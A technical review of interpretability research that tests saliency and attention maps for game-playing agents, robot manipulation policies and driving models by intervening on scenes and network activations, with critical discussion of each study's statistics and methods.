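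Some of the claims would be hard to test. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, one explanation was that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Others could have been tested but weren't. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) describes an agent whose attention moves to the end of a finished tunnel through the bricks in *Breakout*, and suggests that the agent sees shooting the ball through it as a good strategy. Three claims did come with an experiment, and one of the experiments was simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that an agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

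Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For the tunnel, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to aim the ball there. The experimenter then changes the game in a way that should leave the concept intact and checks whether the saliency map changes as the claim implies.

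They made the changes with ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which every part of the game state can be adjusted. Blurring or masking changes only the pixels, not the game state. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which change something else relevant along with the thing of interest. For example, moving the player also changes its position relative to every enemy.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

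They trained one agent on *Breakout* and one on *Amidar*, in which the player walks along a grid of passages and avoids enemies. They made three types of saliency map for each agent: gradients, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and object maps, which paint over one recognised object at a time with the background colour.

In *Breakout*, the researchers slid the wall of bricks sideways, and in a second version they also moved the ball and paddle to the left. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright patch on the saliency map should have followed the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right. The general claim about tunnels failed because the brightness depended on where the tunnel was.

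In *Amidar*, the score displayed on the screen was often as bright as the player in the saliency maps. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to track its place on its usual route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, showed random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps changed in every case, often because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. For the object maps, the correlation between changes in reward and brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. Even that may be partly an artefact, because after the agent died, the researchers held the reward at its last value and set the brightness to zero.

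The third claim was that enemies get brighter as they approach, because the agent has learned to spot and avoid nearby ones. The object maps showed no consistent link between distance and brightness across the five enemies. The blur maps showed a weak one, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so somebody watching the videos might well have noticed it. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of them and stayed weak for the fifth (−0.13).

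Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't be trusted to explain behaviour without further experiments. Their results support this conclusion well, but don't prove that the maps were unfaithful. The researchers assumed that an agent that understands tunnels would respond to a tunnel anywhere. This agent may have learned something narrower, such as a pattern of bricks near one edge, and in that case a map that fades when the wall moves is accurate. The maps also correctly marked the *Amidar* score as important, since tampering with it changed how well the agent did. But the score's brightness on the maps didn't reliably show how the agent used it.

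The enemy test has a similar gap, because it measured how brightness varied with distance but not whether the agent reacted to the enemies that had moved. If the agent ignored distance, the brightness in an accurate map would not vary with it. A direct test of the maps would compare each enemy's brightness with the change in the agent's action when that enemy moves or disappears.

Later work has partly filled this gap. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five perturbation-based methods on four games. They tested whether each map depended on the agent's learned weights and how the agent's output changed as they degraded the input. They also note that, unlike classifiers, many game agents output a number for each action that combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. A highlighted enemy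 may therefore reflect the danger of the situation and have no bearing on which way to go. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network to draw a map for each action, and reports better faithfulness than five alternatives in six environments.

Other studies have compared saliency maps with where human players look. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one in which the agent's maps grew closer to human gaze as it learned. Similarity to human gaze measures only a map's plausibility. In November 2025, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described the use of saliency maps on game agents as mainly exploratory.

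### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested their explanation by editing the network. Their agent plays *CoinRun*, a game with randomly generated levels in which it must jump over buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end. To find which parts of a hidden layer raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success, they applied integrated gradients to the layer's activations instead of the pixels, with a baseline of zero.

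This gives a score for every channel at every position, which is too many scores to inspect. They compressed the scores with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table as a few recurring combinations of channels, each with a strength at every position. The result resembles a very small SAE dictionary. They named each combination by looking at the image patches that activated it most, and found ones for coins, buzzsaws, and enemies moving left.

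To check the name "buzzsaw", they took its direction $v$ and multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This blocks anything along $v$ and passes everything else. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed. The last row is the original agent in a game that doesn't draw the buzzsaws but keeps them deadly.

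| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made the agent fail more often at buzzsaws and changed almost nothing else, which is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture. However, the last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Hiding the buzzsaws raised failures to 32%, while the edit raised them to 12.76%, about two fifths of the way there. Repeated edits got about halfway before they damaged other abilities, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Without the hidden buzzsaws for comparison, readers could easily have mistaken the 12.76%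 failure rate for complete blindness to them.

Hilton and colleagues also found that interpretable features depended on varied training. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on only 100 fixed levels, compared with 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on few levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and their features picked out irrelevant background objects. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could partly guess which agent they were rating, so Hilton and colleagues treat the trend as illustrative.

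### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested internal channels in a policy that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through a maze to find cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it is somewhere else, the policy sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes split, were correct in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing the cheese was correct in 71.4%.

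About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. By looking at these channels, Mini and colleagues found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the policy uses them, the researchers replaced the 11 channels' values with those from a different maze. The policy's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the policy mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

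They could also steer the policy by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen spot. To measure how well this worked, they took the path of $n$ steps from the start to that spot and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gave to the correct moves:

$$\left( \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right)^{1/n}$$

The mean keeps distant targets from scoring badly just because they take more steps to reach. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the 11 channels can't be the whole mechanism. The buzzsaw test had also exposed an incomplete explanation by changing the game itself.

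Mini and colleagues call the channels representations of a goal. The results also fit a simpler reading, in which the channels carry the cheese's position and later layers determine whether the agent goes there. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* gives some support for this reading. It reports that some channels in the last convolutional layer indicate which way to go, and that these often point to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers have since applied the approach to agents that plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a network for the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban* that stores its future moves in particular channels, one for each direction of a push.

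### What depended on the game, and what on the network

A game, like other simulators, has advantages over a photograph because the experimenter can move the tunnel, falsify the score, or hide the buzzsaw while leaving it deadly, and can repeat the run thousands of times. The original *CoinRun* agent hit a buzzsaw in about 37 of 10,000 levels, too rarely to measure in the 50 rollouts per task that are common in robotics.

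Even a correctly drawn screen can show a situation the agent has never seen. No *Amidar* game starts with 3,000 points and counts down, so the agent may play poorly there partly because the score is unfamiliar. *CoinRun* avoids much of this problem because its levels vary so widely that a new arrangement of buzzsaws isn't unusual. A robot policy trained in a few kitchens is more like the *Amidar* agent, since an altered scene is more likely to be unfamiliar to it.

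The methods that look inside the network depend more on its design. Mini and colleagues could spot the cheese channels by eye because convolutional layers preserve the layout of the screen, and Bojarski and colleagues need a stack of such layers to multiply together to make their map. Hilton and colleagues deliberately made their network easier to interpret by using five convolutional layers instead of the usual 12. With five, the object features were concentrated in one layer, but with 12 they were spread over several and mixed with features that made less sense. Even the maze policy, which Mini and colleagues considered large enough to be challenging, has only 3.5 million parameters, while OpenVLA has about 2,000 times as many.

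Blurring the screen, planting a cue and changing the game's state require only the model's inputs and outputs, so these tests can also be used on transformers. Researchers now use similar edits to test attribution on robot policies. Atrey and colleagues expect agents with memory to complicate the tests. Their own agents chose each move from the latest frames, but an agent with memory may still be responding to where the wall of bricks was before the experimenter moved it.

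## Do attribution maps show what a robot policy relies on?

Papers on robot policies now often include heat maps, usually of attention. *WorldGuide* (2026) shows attention gathering on grippers, handles and bowls, and uses this to explain why the policy copes with new scenes. *LaST-R1* (2026) takes a shift in brightness from an object to its destination as confirmation that the policy's perception matches its movements. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) use a modified Grad-CAM to explain why the open policy Octo did badly in industrial simulations. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares attention with where people look, which tests only plausibility. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) is more cautious and calls its maps a qualitative diagnostic, not a causal attribution.

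Few researchers have tested attribution maps by changing what the robot sees. In the most detailed attempt, *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues build a map from the effects of blurring and compare it with attention.

### From random blurs to a heat map

They call their map the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). To compute it for one moment of a recording, they lay a 7-by-7 grid over each camera image and generate 100 random masks. Each mask keeps a cell sharp with probability 0.3 and blurs it otherwise. They run the policy on every masked image, square the distance between the new action and the original one, and credit that number to all the cells that the mask blurred. The score of cell $i$ is its average credit:

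$$\text{ISS}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_{k,i})\, \lVert \pi(\tilde{I}_k) - \pi(I) \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, $p$ is the probability that a mask keeps a given cell sharp, $\tilde{I}_k$ is the image under mask $k$, and $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if mask $k$ keeps cell $i$ sharp and 0 if it blurs it. The denominator is the expected number of masks that blur the cell. They compute maps at intervals through the recording and interpolate between them.

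Suppose that the action changes only when the bowl is blurred, and that the squared change is then 1. The bowl's cell scores 1. When a mask blurs the poster, it also blurs the bowl 70% of the time, so the poster scores 0.7 although the policy ignores it. Zhang and colleagues point out that subtracting a constant from every cell would leave the ranking unchanged, which is correct. But the colours on the map exaggerate the importance of everything except the bowl, and a measure that compares whole maps will mostly compare this shared background level. (The paper also calls $p$ a masking ratio in places. If the masks blur only 30% of the image, the poster scores 0.3.)

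The definition behind the score is broader than a change in one action. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's whole distribution over actions moves. For two Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and the same fixed spread $\sigma$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

so the squared change in the mean action gives the same ranking. The actions of π0.5, the policy in these experiments, need not follow a Gaussian. If the arm could pass a mug on either side, the average could hide a change, as with the car and the parked van. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and confine their argument to tasks with one dominant way of moving.

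They chose 100 masks and $p = 0.3$ because this setting disturbed the action least, which is an odd criterion for a method that uses the disturbance as its signal. The results are also odd. Using more masks should make an average steadier without making it larger or smaller, but at $p = 0.3$ the average squared change was 0.0055 with 50 masks, 0.0037 with 100, 0.0041 with 150 and 0.0053 with 200, with stated uncertainties of 0.0001 to 0.0003. Either those uncertainties are too small or something else differed between the runs.

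Computing one map takes 5.18 seconds, while running the policy once takes 0.079 seconds. The developers therefore recommend using the score to analyse recordings, not to monitor a robot as it works.

### Does influence from the background predict failure?

The second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR), is the share of the highest-scoring parts of the map that lie on irrelevant background. If $H_k$ is the top $k$% of the map and $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$ is the nuisance region, then

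$$\text{NMR@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H_k \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H_k|}\right]$$

Walls, reflections and distractor objects all count as nuisance, and the simulator supplies their outlines. On a real robot, a segmentation model would have to supply them, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its errors would carry over into the ratio.

They fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks, then tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones, running 25 trials per task with each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of trials on the original tasks, 29% on 13 new tasks with similar objects or motions, and 17% on ten new tasks with neither. Tasks with a higher NMR tended to have lower success rates. This correlation was strongest, at −0.77, when they used the top 10% of the map, and they describe it as slightly weaker at the other four cut-offs they tried.

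The plot's 205 points, one per task and seed, are not independent. On 13 of the 18 familiar tasks, the success rate was identical for all five seeds. Putting groceries in a cupboard, for example, succeeded 28% of the time for every seed, although independent batches of 25 trials would typically differ by about nine percentage points. The seeds probably shared most of their scenes. If we treat only the 41 tasks as independent, a correlation of −0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.87 to −0.61, so the association still looks real.

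It is much less clear why high NMR goes with failure. The analysis mixes tasks the policy had practised with tasks it had never seen, and easy tasks with hard ones. The policy always pushed the right buttons, for example, but never got a ring onto a square peg. A policy that doesn't know what to do will fail, and it may also respond weakly to everything, which would spread its influence map over the background. In that case, high NMR would be a useful warning that a task is unfamiliar, but not evidence that the background caused the failures. Comparing successful and failed trials of the same task would remove the differences in difficulty. A better test would be to change the walls and see whether performance drops most on the tasks with the highest NMR.

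The ratio also depends on how much of the image the relevant regions fill. If they fill only 5%, at least half of the top 10% has to fall on the background, however good the policy is. The coarse grid adds to this problem because an object smaller than a cell shares its score with its surroundings. The ratio can also change with how the background is altered. For one moment of the jar-closing task, the front camera's NMR was 0.24 when the experimenters altered the background's texture but 0.56 when they warped its shape.

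The label "nuisance" also reflects an assumption about what an ideal policy should use. A mug unrelated to the instruction counts as a distractor, but a good policy has to notice it if it is in the way. A shadow can show how high the gripper is above the table. Under NMR, sensible use of either would count as a fault.

### Do the maps follow the action?

To test whether the maps are faithful, Zhang and colleagues changed the background in 1,000 episodes by warping its shape, blurring random patches, or adding a noisy texture. For each edit, they measured how much the map changed and how much the predicted action changed, and correlated the two. They compared ISS with two alternatives that take little compute. One adds up the attention each patch receives inside the vision encoder. The other, token norm, is the length of the vector the encoder produces for the patch.

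Across the three kinds of edit, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS; 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention; and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for token norm. The test favors ISS because both are based on changes in the action. The random blurring also uses the same procedure as the masks used to compute ISS. That second overlap doesn't seem to have mattered much, because ISS led attention by 0.14 to 0.16 for every kind of edit.

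A larger problem is that the test never checks whether the bright parts of a map are in the right place. A map can score well by changing whenever the action changes. Suppose a map wrongly highlights the mug, then switches to the plate, also wrongly, whenever an edit changes the action. It would get an excellent score. A more direct test would use the map of the unedited image to predict which edits will move the arm.

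The attention baseline is also weak. Zhang and colleagues took it from the last layer of the vision encoder, before the written instruction enters the computation, so the map is the same whether the robot is told to fetch the bowl or the mug. Its correlations of 0.49 to 0.64 are surprisingly high for a map with no information about the task, probably because larger edits to an image cause larger changes in both the action and almost any map of the image. The same effect presumably explains some of the correlation for ISS. The study includes neither gradient maps nor attention from the action tokens, which is the kind of attention most papers on VLA models show.

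A separate robustness test checked whether the maps stay the same when the action does. It used 200 episodes in which noise barely affected the action, added noise only to the background, and compared the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern.

| Method | Similarity of maps | Squared change in action |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| Attention | 0.959 | 0.002 |
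| Token norm | 0.999 | 0.011 |

The last column should be the same in every row, because none of these methods feeds its map back into the policy, so the map can't affect the action. The paper doesn't explain why the rows differ. It describes the noise as filling the same simulator-defined background in every case, so the rows may come from different episodes or different draws of noise, either in the image or in π0.5's starting point. The column doesn't measure the quality of an explanation. Without it, token norm comes first, not ISS, which Zhang and colleagues report as the best overall.

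The similarity column means little as well. In the earlier example, the bowl's cell scores 1 and the other 48 cells score 0.7. Compare that map with one in which the poster scores 1 and everything else, including the bowl, scores 0.7:

$$\cos = \frac{47 \times 0.7^2 + 2 \times 0.7}{1 + 48 \times 0.7^2} \approx 0.996$$

Two maps that highlight entirely different objects would be more alike than the average pair in the ISS row. If the masks blur only 30% of the image, their similarity falls to 0.91. Subtracting the background level before comparing the maps would make the test more informative.

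ISS at least measures how the action changes when part of the image becomes unreadable, which attention doesn't, and nothing above shows that it is a bad map. But its lead over two baselines from the vision encoder is weak evidence that it is the most faithful map available.

### What attention from the action leaves out

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) study attention from the action to the image patches, which is the more relevant kind, and also cover up objects during live runs. On ten long LIBERO tasks, the patch that received the most attention in OpenVLA lay on the robot or a task object 96% of the time. For π0.5 the figure was 63%, although those regions received a slightly larger share of its total attention (0.63, against 0.59 for OpenVLA).

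They then painted background over parts of the camera image while the policy controlled the arm. Hidden objects were still physically there, so a policy that didn't need to see them could still have succeeded. Hiding the target object lowered average success by 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's success more, by 69 points. Masking the background also lowered average success for every model tested.

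These results roughly agree with the attention maps, since both give weight to the robot and the objects, but they don't show that the maps are accurate in detail. Shi and colleagues report attention and masking as separate findings, and don't test whether hiding an object lowers performance more in scenes where it receives more attention. The trivial map of the gripper and its nearest object would agree with the masking results about as well.

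Another of their experiments raises a more serious problem for attention maps. They blocked the action tokens' attention to the image, which is what such a map displays, and in a separate run blocked attention to the text instead. The table gives success rates over 200 attempts per suite.

| Policy | Blocked during action generation | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
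| π0.5 | Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Attention to image | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Attention to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenVLA | Nothing | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Attention to image | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenVLA | Attention to text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

π0.5 fails almost completely without its direct view of the image. OpenVLA still completes 44% of the Spatial attempts. Its text tokens come after the image patches, so they can collect visual information and pass it on to the action. When Shi and colleagues blocked the exchange between image and text before action generation, OpenVLA's success fell to zero in all four suites, even though the action tokens could still attend to the image.

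Blocking connections puts a network in a state that never occurred in training, so a collapse in performance may overstate how much the network normally relies on them. Shi and colleagues give a similar warning. The attempts that still succeed are stronger evidence, because damage is unlikely to create an ability that wasn't there. For OpenVLA, a map of attention from action to image probably omits an important route by which the image affects the action. An object could get little attention on the map and still influence the action through the words. The same kind of map may be a better guide to π0.5, where visual information seems to go directly from image to action.

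### Gradients, attention and blurs compared

Few studies compare several kinds of map on one robot policy, and most of those don't evaluate the maps by removing objects. The closest comparison of perturbation with gradients is in navigation. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, applied ISS and integrated gradients to four models that follow written directions through buildings. They marked by hand the regions that mattered for the next move at 200 recorded decision points. The table shows what fraction of the brightest 1%, 10% and 50% of each map lay inside those regions.

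| Model | ISS, 1% | Gradients, 1% | ISS, 10% | Gradients, 10% | ISS, 50% | Gradients, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

ISS does better at its brightest points for three of the models, but there is little difference for NaVILA or for the top half of the maps. This test is a form of the pointing game, so it measures agreement with people. Makowski and colleagues conclude that the models are about as sensitive to irrelevant regions as to relevant ones, which may be true, but inaccurate maps would give the same numbers.

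Makowski and colleagues also found no apparent correlation between a model's sensitivity on recordings and its success in live runs. When they blurred the earlier images in CorrectNav's memory, its predicted moves on recordings changed substantially, yet it was the most robust model in live runs, where its success fell from 56% to 36% with 90% of the images blurred. AwareVLN was less sensitive on recordings, but its live success fell from 58% to 16%. This doesn't contradict the correlation of −0.77 for manipulation tasks, because NMR measures where the influence lies and not how much there is, but it is a reason for caution in predicting success from changes in single actions.

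*See like a Robot* (2026) has the best-controlled masking test for manipulation, using a policy that receives the 3D position of every pixel. Its gradient maps highlight the target object, and masking the target and the robot lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks. Masks of the same size did less harm elsewhere, with 51.5% success when the mask covered an irrelevant spot and 52.5% when it covered scattered pixels, so mask size alone doesn't explain the drop. These results support the gradient maps only at the level of one large region and don't show that the maps rank objects correctly.

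Gradient and attention maps can also differ for the same policy. *STAR* (2026) describes a way to adjust a policy's internal action signal while the policy runs. With the adjustment, gradient maps put more weight on the target object in all five parts of a modified LIBERO benchmark, but attention didn't visibly shift. Both maps may be accurate, since a policy can rely more on the information from an image patch without attending to that patch more.

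No published work seems to rank gradient, attention and perturbation maps by how well they predict the effect of removing individual objects from a manipulation scene. Most of what such a ranking needs already exists. *OGAM* (2026), which monitors policies as they run, weights attention by its influence on the action and sums it within each object's outline, giving one number per object to compare with the removal effects. Measuring those effects on recorded frames would also take little computing time. At the speed that Zhang and colleagues measured, running π0.5 once on a full scene and once without each of six objects would take about half a second, or roughly a tenth of the time needed for one ISS map, not counting rendering.

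## What happens when objects vanish from a driving model's view?

Researchers have removed thousands of objects from driving scenes and measured how each removal affects a driving model. The measurements are noisy, which limits their value for grading saliency maps. Many driving models also write out a reason before they produce a path, and this kind of explanation can be tested too.

### Road users that shouldn't matter

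In an early large test, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (*Causal Agents*, 2022) studied models that predict a self-driving car's path from a map and a list of tracked road users. Deleting a cyclist from the list requires no image editing, so it leaves no outline or shadow. Five people reviewed each recorded drive and marked every road user that might have influenced the driver. The researchers kept every road user that at least one reviewer had marked, on average 13% of those present, and deleted the rest.

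They measured accuracy with minADE, which takes the closest of six predicted paths and averages its distance from the recorded route. Deleting the supposedly irrelevant road users changed this distance by 25 to 38%, depending on the model. Some predictions improved and others got worse, so average accuracy barely changed.

Part of the effect came from how many road users disappeared at once. Deleting all the irrelevant ones changed minADE by 0.131 m on average across the models, almost as much as deleting the relevant ones (0.145 m). When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as relevant ones, the change fell to 0.051 m. The models therefore responded more to the road users that people had marked as relevant, and some of the 0.131 m change may be a reaction to unusually empty streets.

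They also found scenes in which the predicted path broke the rules of the map once the irrelevant road users were removed. They suspect the models had been using other vehicles to work out where the road runs. If so, a benchmark based on the human labels would penalise a faithful saliency map, as the pointing game can.

### Counter-nuScenes

Panda and colleagues applied the idea to camera images. From each of 210 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, they took the front-camera frame with the most detected objects. They then used Gemini's image editor to paint out one object at a time, producing a collection of 3,062 edited frames they call Counter-nuScenes. For each edited frame, they measured how far the removal shifted Alpamayo 1's mean path, both on average along the path (AD) and at its end (FD).

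| Removed object | Number | Mean AD (m) | Mean FD (m) | How often it had the largest AD in its scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 1.889 | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 1.419 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 1.399 | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 1.318 | 7.9% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.984 | 5.0% |

Buses and trucks rank highest, but removing them also leaves the largest areas for the editor to fill. The top-ranked object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second 13,932. Some of the effect of removing a bus may therefore come from the filled-in background. Panda and colleagues also built an editing pipeline from open tools, and running both editing methods on the same objects would help settle this.

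Size can't explain why traffic lights rank above cars. Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green one. Red and green lights are about the same size, so the editing alone should disturb the path about equally. The gap therefore suggests that the model responds to the signal, and it is stronger evidence of this than the ranking.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. The scenes also differ in more than the light. If some of the sampled paths at a red light remain stationary and others move forward, the mean path will vary more by chance, whichever object the experimenter removes. A sham edit in the same frames would show how much of the 0.758 m is due to this variation. Chance also matters for the fire hydrant result, since the collection had only 17 hydrants, and their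 mean AD of 0.540 m was higher than that of traffic lights.

### A ranking that changes with the random seed

Panda and colleagues ran the whole experiment with three random seeds and ranked the objects in each scene by AD each time. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank. Of the objects in the top three, 39.7% stayed there, and an object's highest and lowest ranks were 4.7 places apart on average. The results for FD were almost the same.

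These rankings are unstable but not random. The average scene has about 15 objects. If each run ranked 15 objects at random, fewer than 1% of objects would keep the same rank in all three runs, and 4% of the first run's top three would stay in the top three in both other runs.

The instability limits the score that any saliency map can achieve. Let $r$ be the correlation between the rankings from two runs. A map that matched the model's long-run average ranking perfectly could then expect a correlation with a single run of only about

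$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{r}$$

A spread of 4.7 places among 15 objects is roughly what $r = 0.6$ would produce, so the ceiling would be about 0.77. Averaging $k$ runs before ranking raises it to

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

which is about 0.90 for three runs. But more runs reduce only the random variation. If the editor leaves a shadow behind, the shadow is there under every seed.

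Panda and colleagues read the instability as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object and responds to the scene as a whole. That could be true, but changing the seed changes only the random sampling, not the scene or the model's weights, and the ranking should settle with enough sampled paths. The unstable ranks are therefore better evidence about the measurement than about the model. They also report that the most influential object in a scene averaged 2.4 standard deviations above the scene's mean. They take this as a sign that one object often dominates, but the largest of 15 random draws from an exponential distribution would average 2.3 standard deviations above the distribution's mean.

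They also found that in 49.3% of removals, the best sampled path moved closer to the route the human driver had taken. They suggest that the model was relying too heavily on some of those objects, but we would also expect about half if removals shifted the best path at random. Roelofs and colleagues saw accuracy improve in 43% of examples even when they deleted the road users that people considered relevant. The recorded route is also a poor standard for an edited scene, because if the driver braked for a car that has since been removed, a good model should depart from the recording.

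For all of these results, Panda and colleagues gave the model a single still image from the front camera and set the other cameras to zero. A still can't show whether a van is parked or pulling out, and black side cameras are probably unfamiliar to the model. This setup isolates the edit, but the ranking may differ when the model has all its cameras and a few moments of video.

### What changes inside the model

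Panda and colleagues traced the removals through the network by comparing its activations for the original and edited frames. They measured the change as one minus the cosine similarity, so it is zero when two activation vectors point the same way. They paid special attention to what they call the hand-off token, the last token that the language model processes before a second network, the trajectory expert, generates the path. They sorted the removals into four patterns by whether the change at this token and the change in the path's accuracy were each above or below their medians.

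| Pattern | Change at hand-off token | Change in accuracy | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Above median | Above median | 33.0% |
| Transparent | Below median | Below median | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | Above median | Below median | 16.9% |
| Silent | Below median | Above median | 16.9% |

If the two changes were unrelated, each pattern would account for 25% of removals, so the hand-off token carries some information about what will happen to the path. Some silent removals barely changed the token yet shifted the path by up to 1.18 m.

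A simple explanation is that a removed object can influence the path through any of about 3,000 tokens, of which the hand-off token is only one. Each layer of the trajectory expert attends to what the matching layer of the language model has stored for every token, including the image patches, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes. This design also undermines the claim that the expert amplifies small differences more than a hundredfold on average, because that ratio divides the change in the expert by the change at the last token alone.

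One of the measurements also appears to be wrong. In the vision encoder, the change at the removed object's patches, measured as one minus cosine similarity, was about $-10^{-7}$. This measure can't be negative, and a value this small is typical of rounding error, but Panda and colleagues take the negative sign to mean that the painted region is more consistent with itself than the original was. The later layers differ between the images, so the encoder outputs must differ somewhere, and the comparison probably missed the relevant activations.

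They also tried the logit lens, a technique from language model research that passes activations from a middle layer through the model's final word-predicting step to show which words they make most likely. If the model represents a bus as "bus", removing the bus should make that word less likely at its patches. The probabilities changed by only about 0.00001, and for buses the word became slightly more likely after removal. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't represent objects as vocabulary-level concepts at any layer. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the logit lens can't read object categories from these activations. A probe trained on the same patches might find them. Activation patching at the bus's patches would show whether the path depends on the information stored there.

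### Grading attention in a simulator

Objects can be removed more cleanly when a model receives a list of them instead of camera images. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans from a road map and an object list, in more than 80,000 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. They removed each object in turn and used the results to evaluate the model's attention.

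They also measured a noise floor. The order of the list should make no difference, but reordering it changes PlanT's plan slightly. In 99% of cases the change was below 2.0 m/s in planned speed and below 1.5 m in the average position of the path. They therefore define the relevance of object $o$ as

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

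where $\Delta v_o$ is the change in planned speed when the object disappears and $\text{ADE}_o$ is the average gap between the two paths. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ exceeds 1.

The attention method adds up each object's attention over all layers, ranks the objects by their totals, and flags those above the first sharp drop. Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention flagged, and precision is the share of flagged objects that were relevant. The table gives the best recall and the best precision, which came from different settings for how sharp the drop must be.

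| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | None in the data | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention usually found the relevant object when there was only one, but only about half of them when there were two. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this to a tendency to flag whatever is directly ahead. PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the vehicle in front, so flagging that vehicle is often right. In one intersection scene, though, attention picked out a car leaving the junction and missed one crossing the planned path. A rule that always flags the vehicle ahead would be a useful baseline, since it might score about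 as well without using the model.

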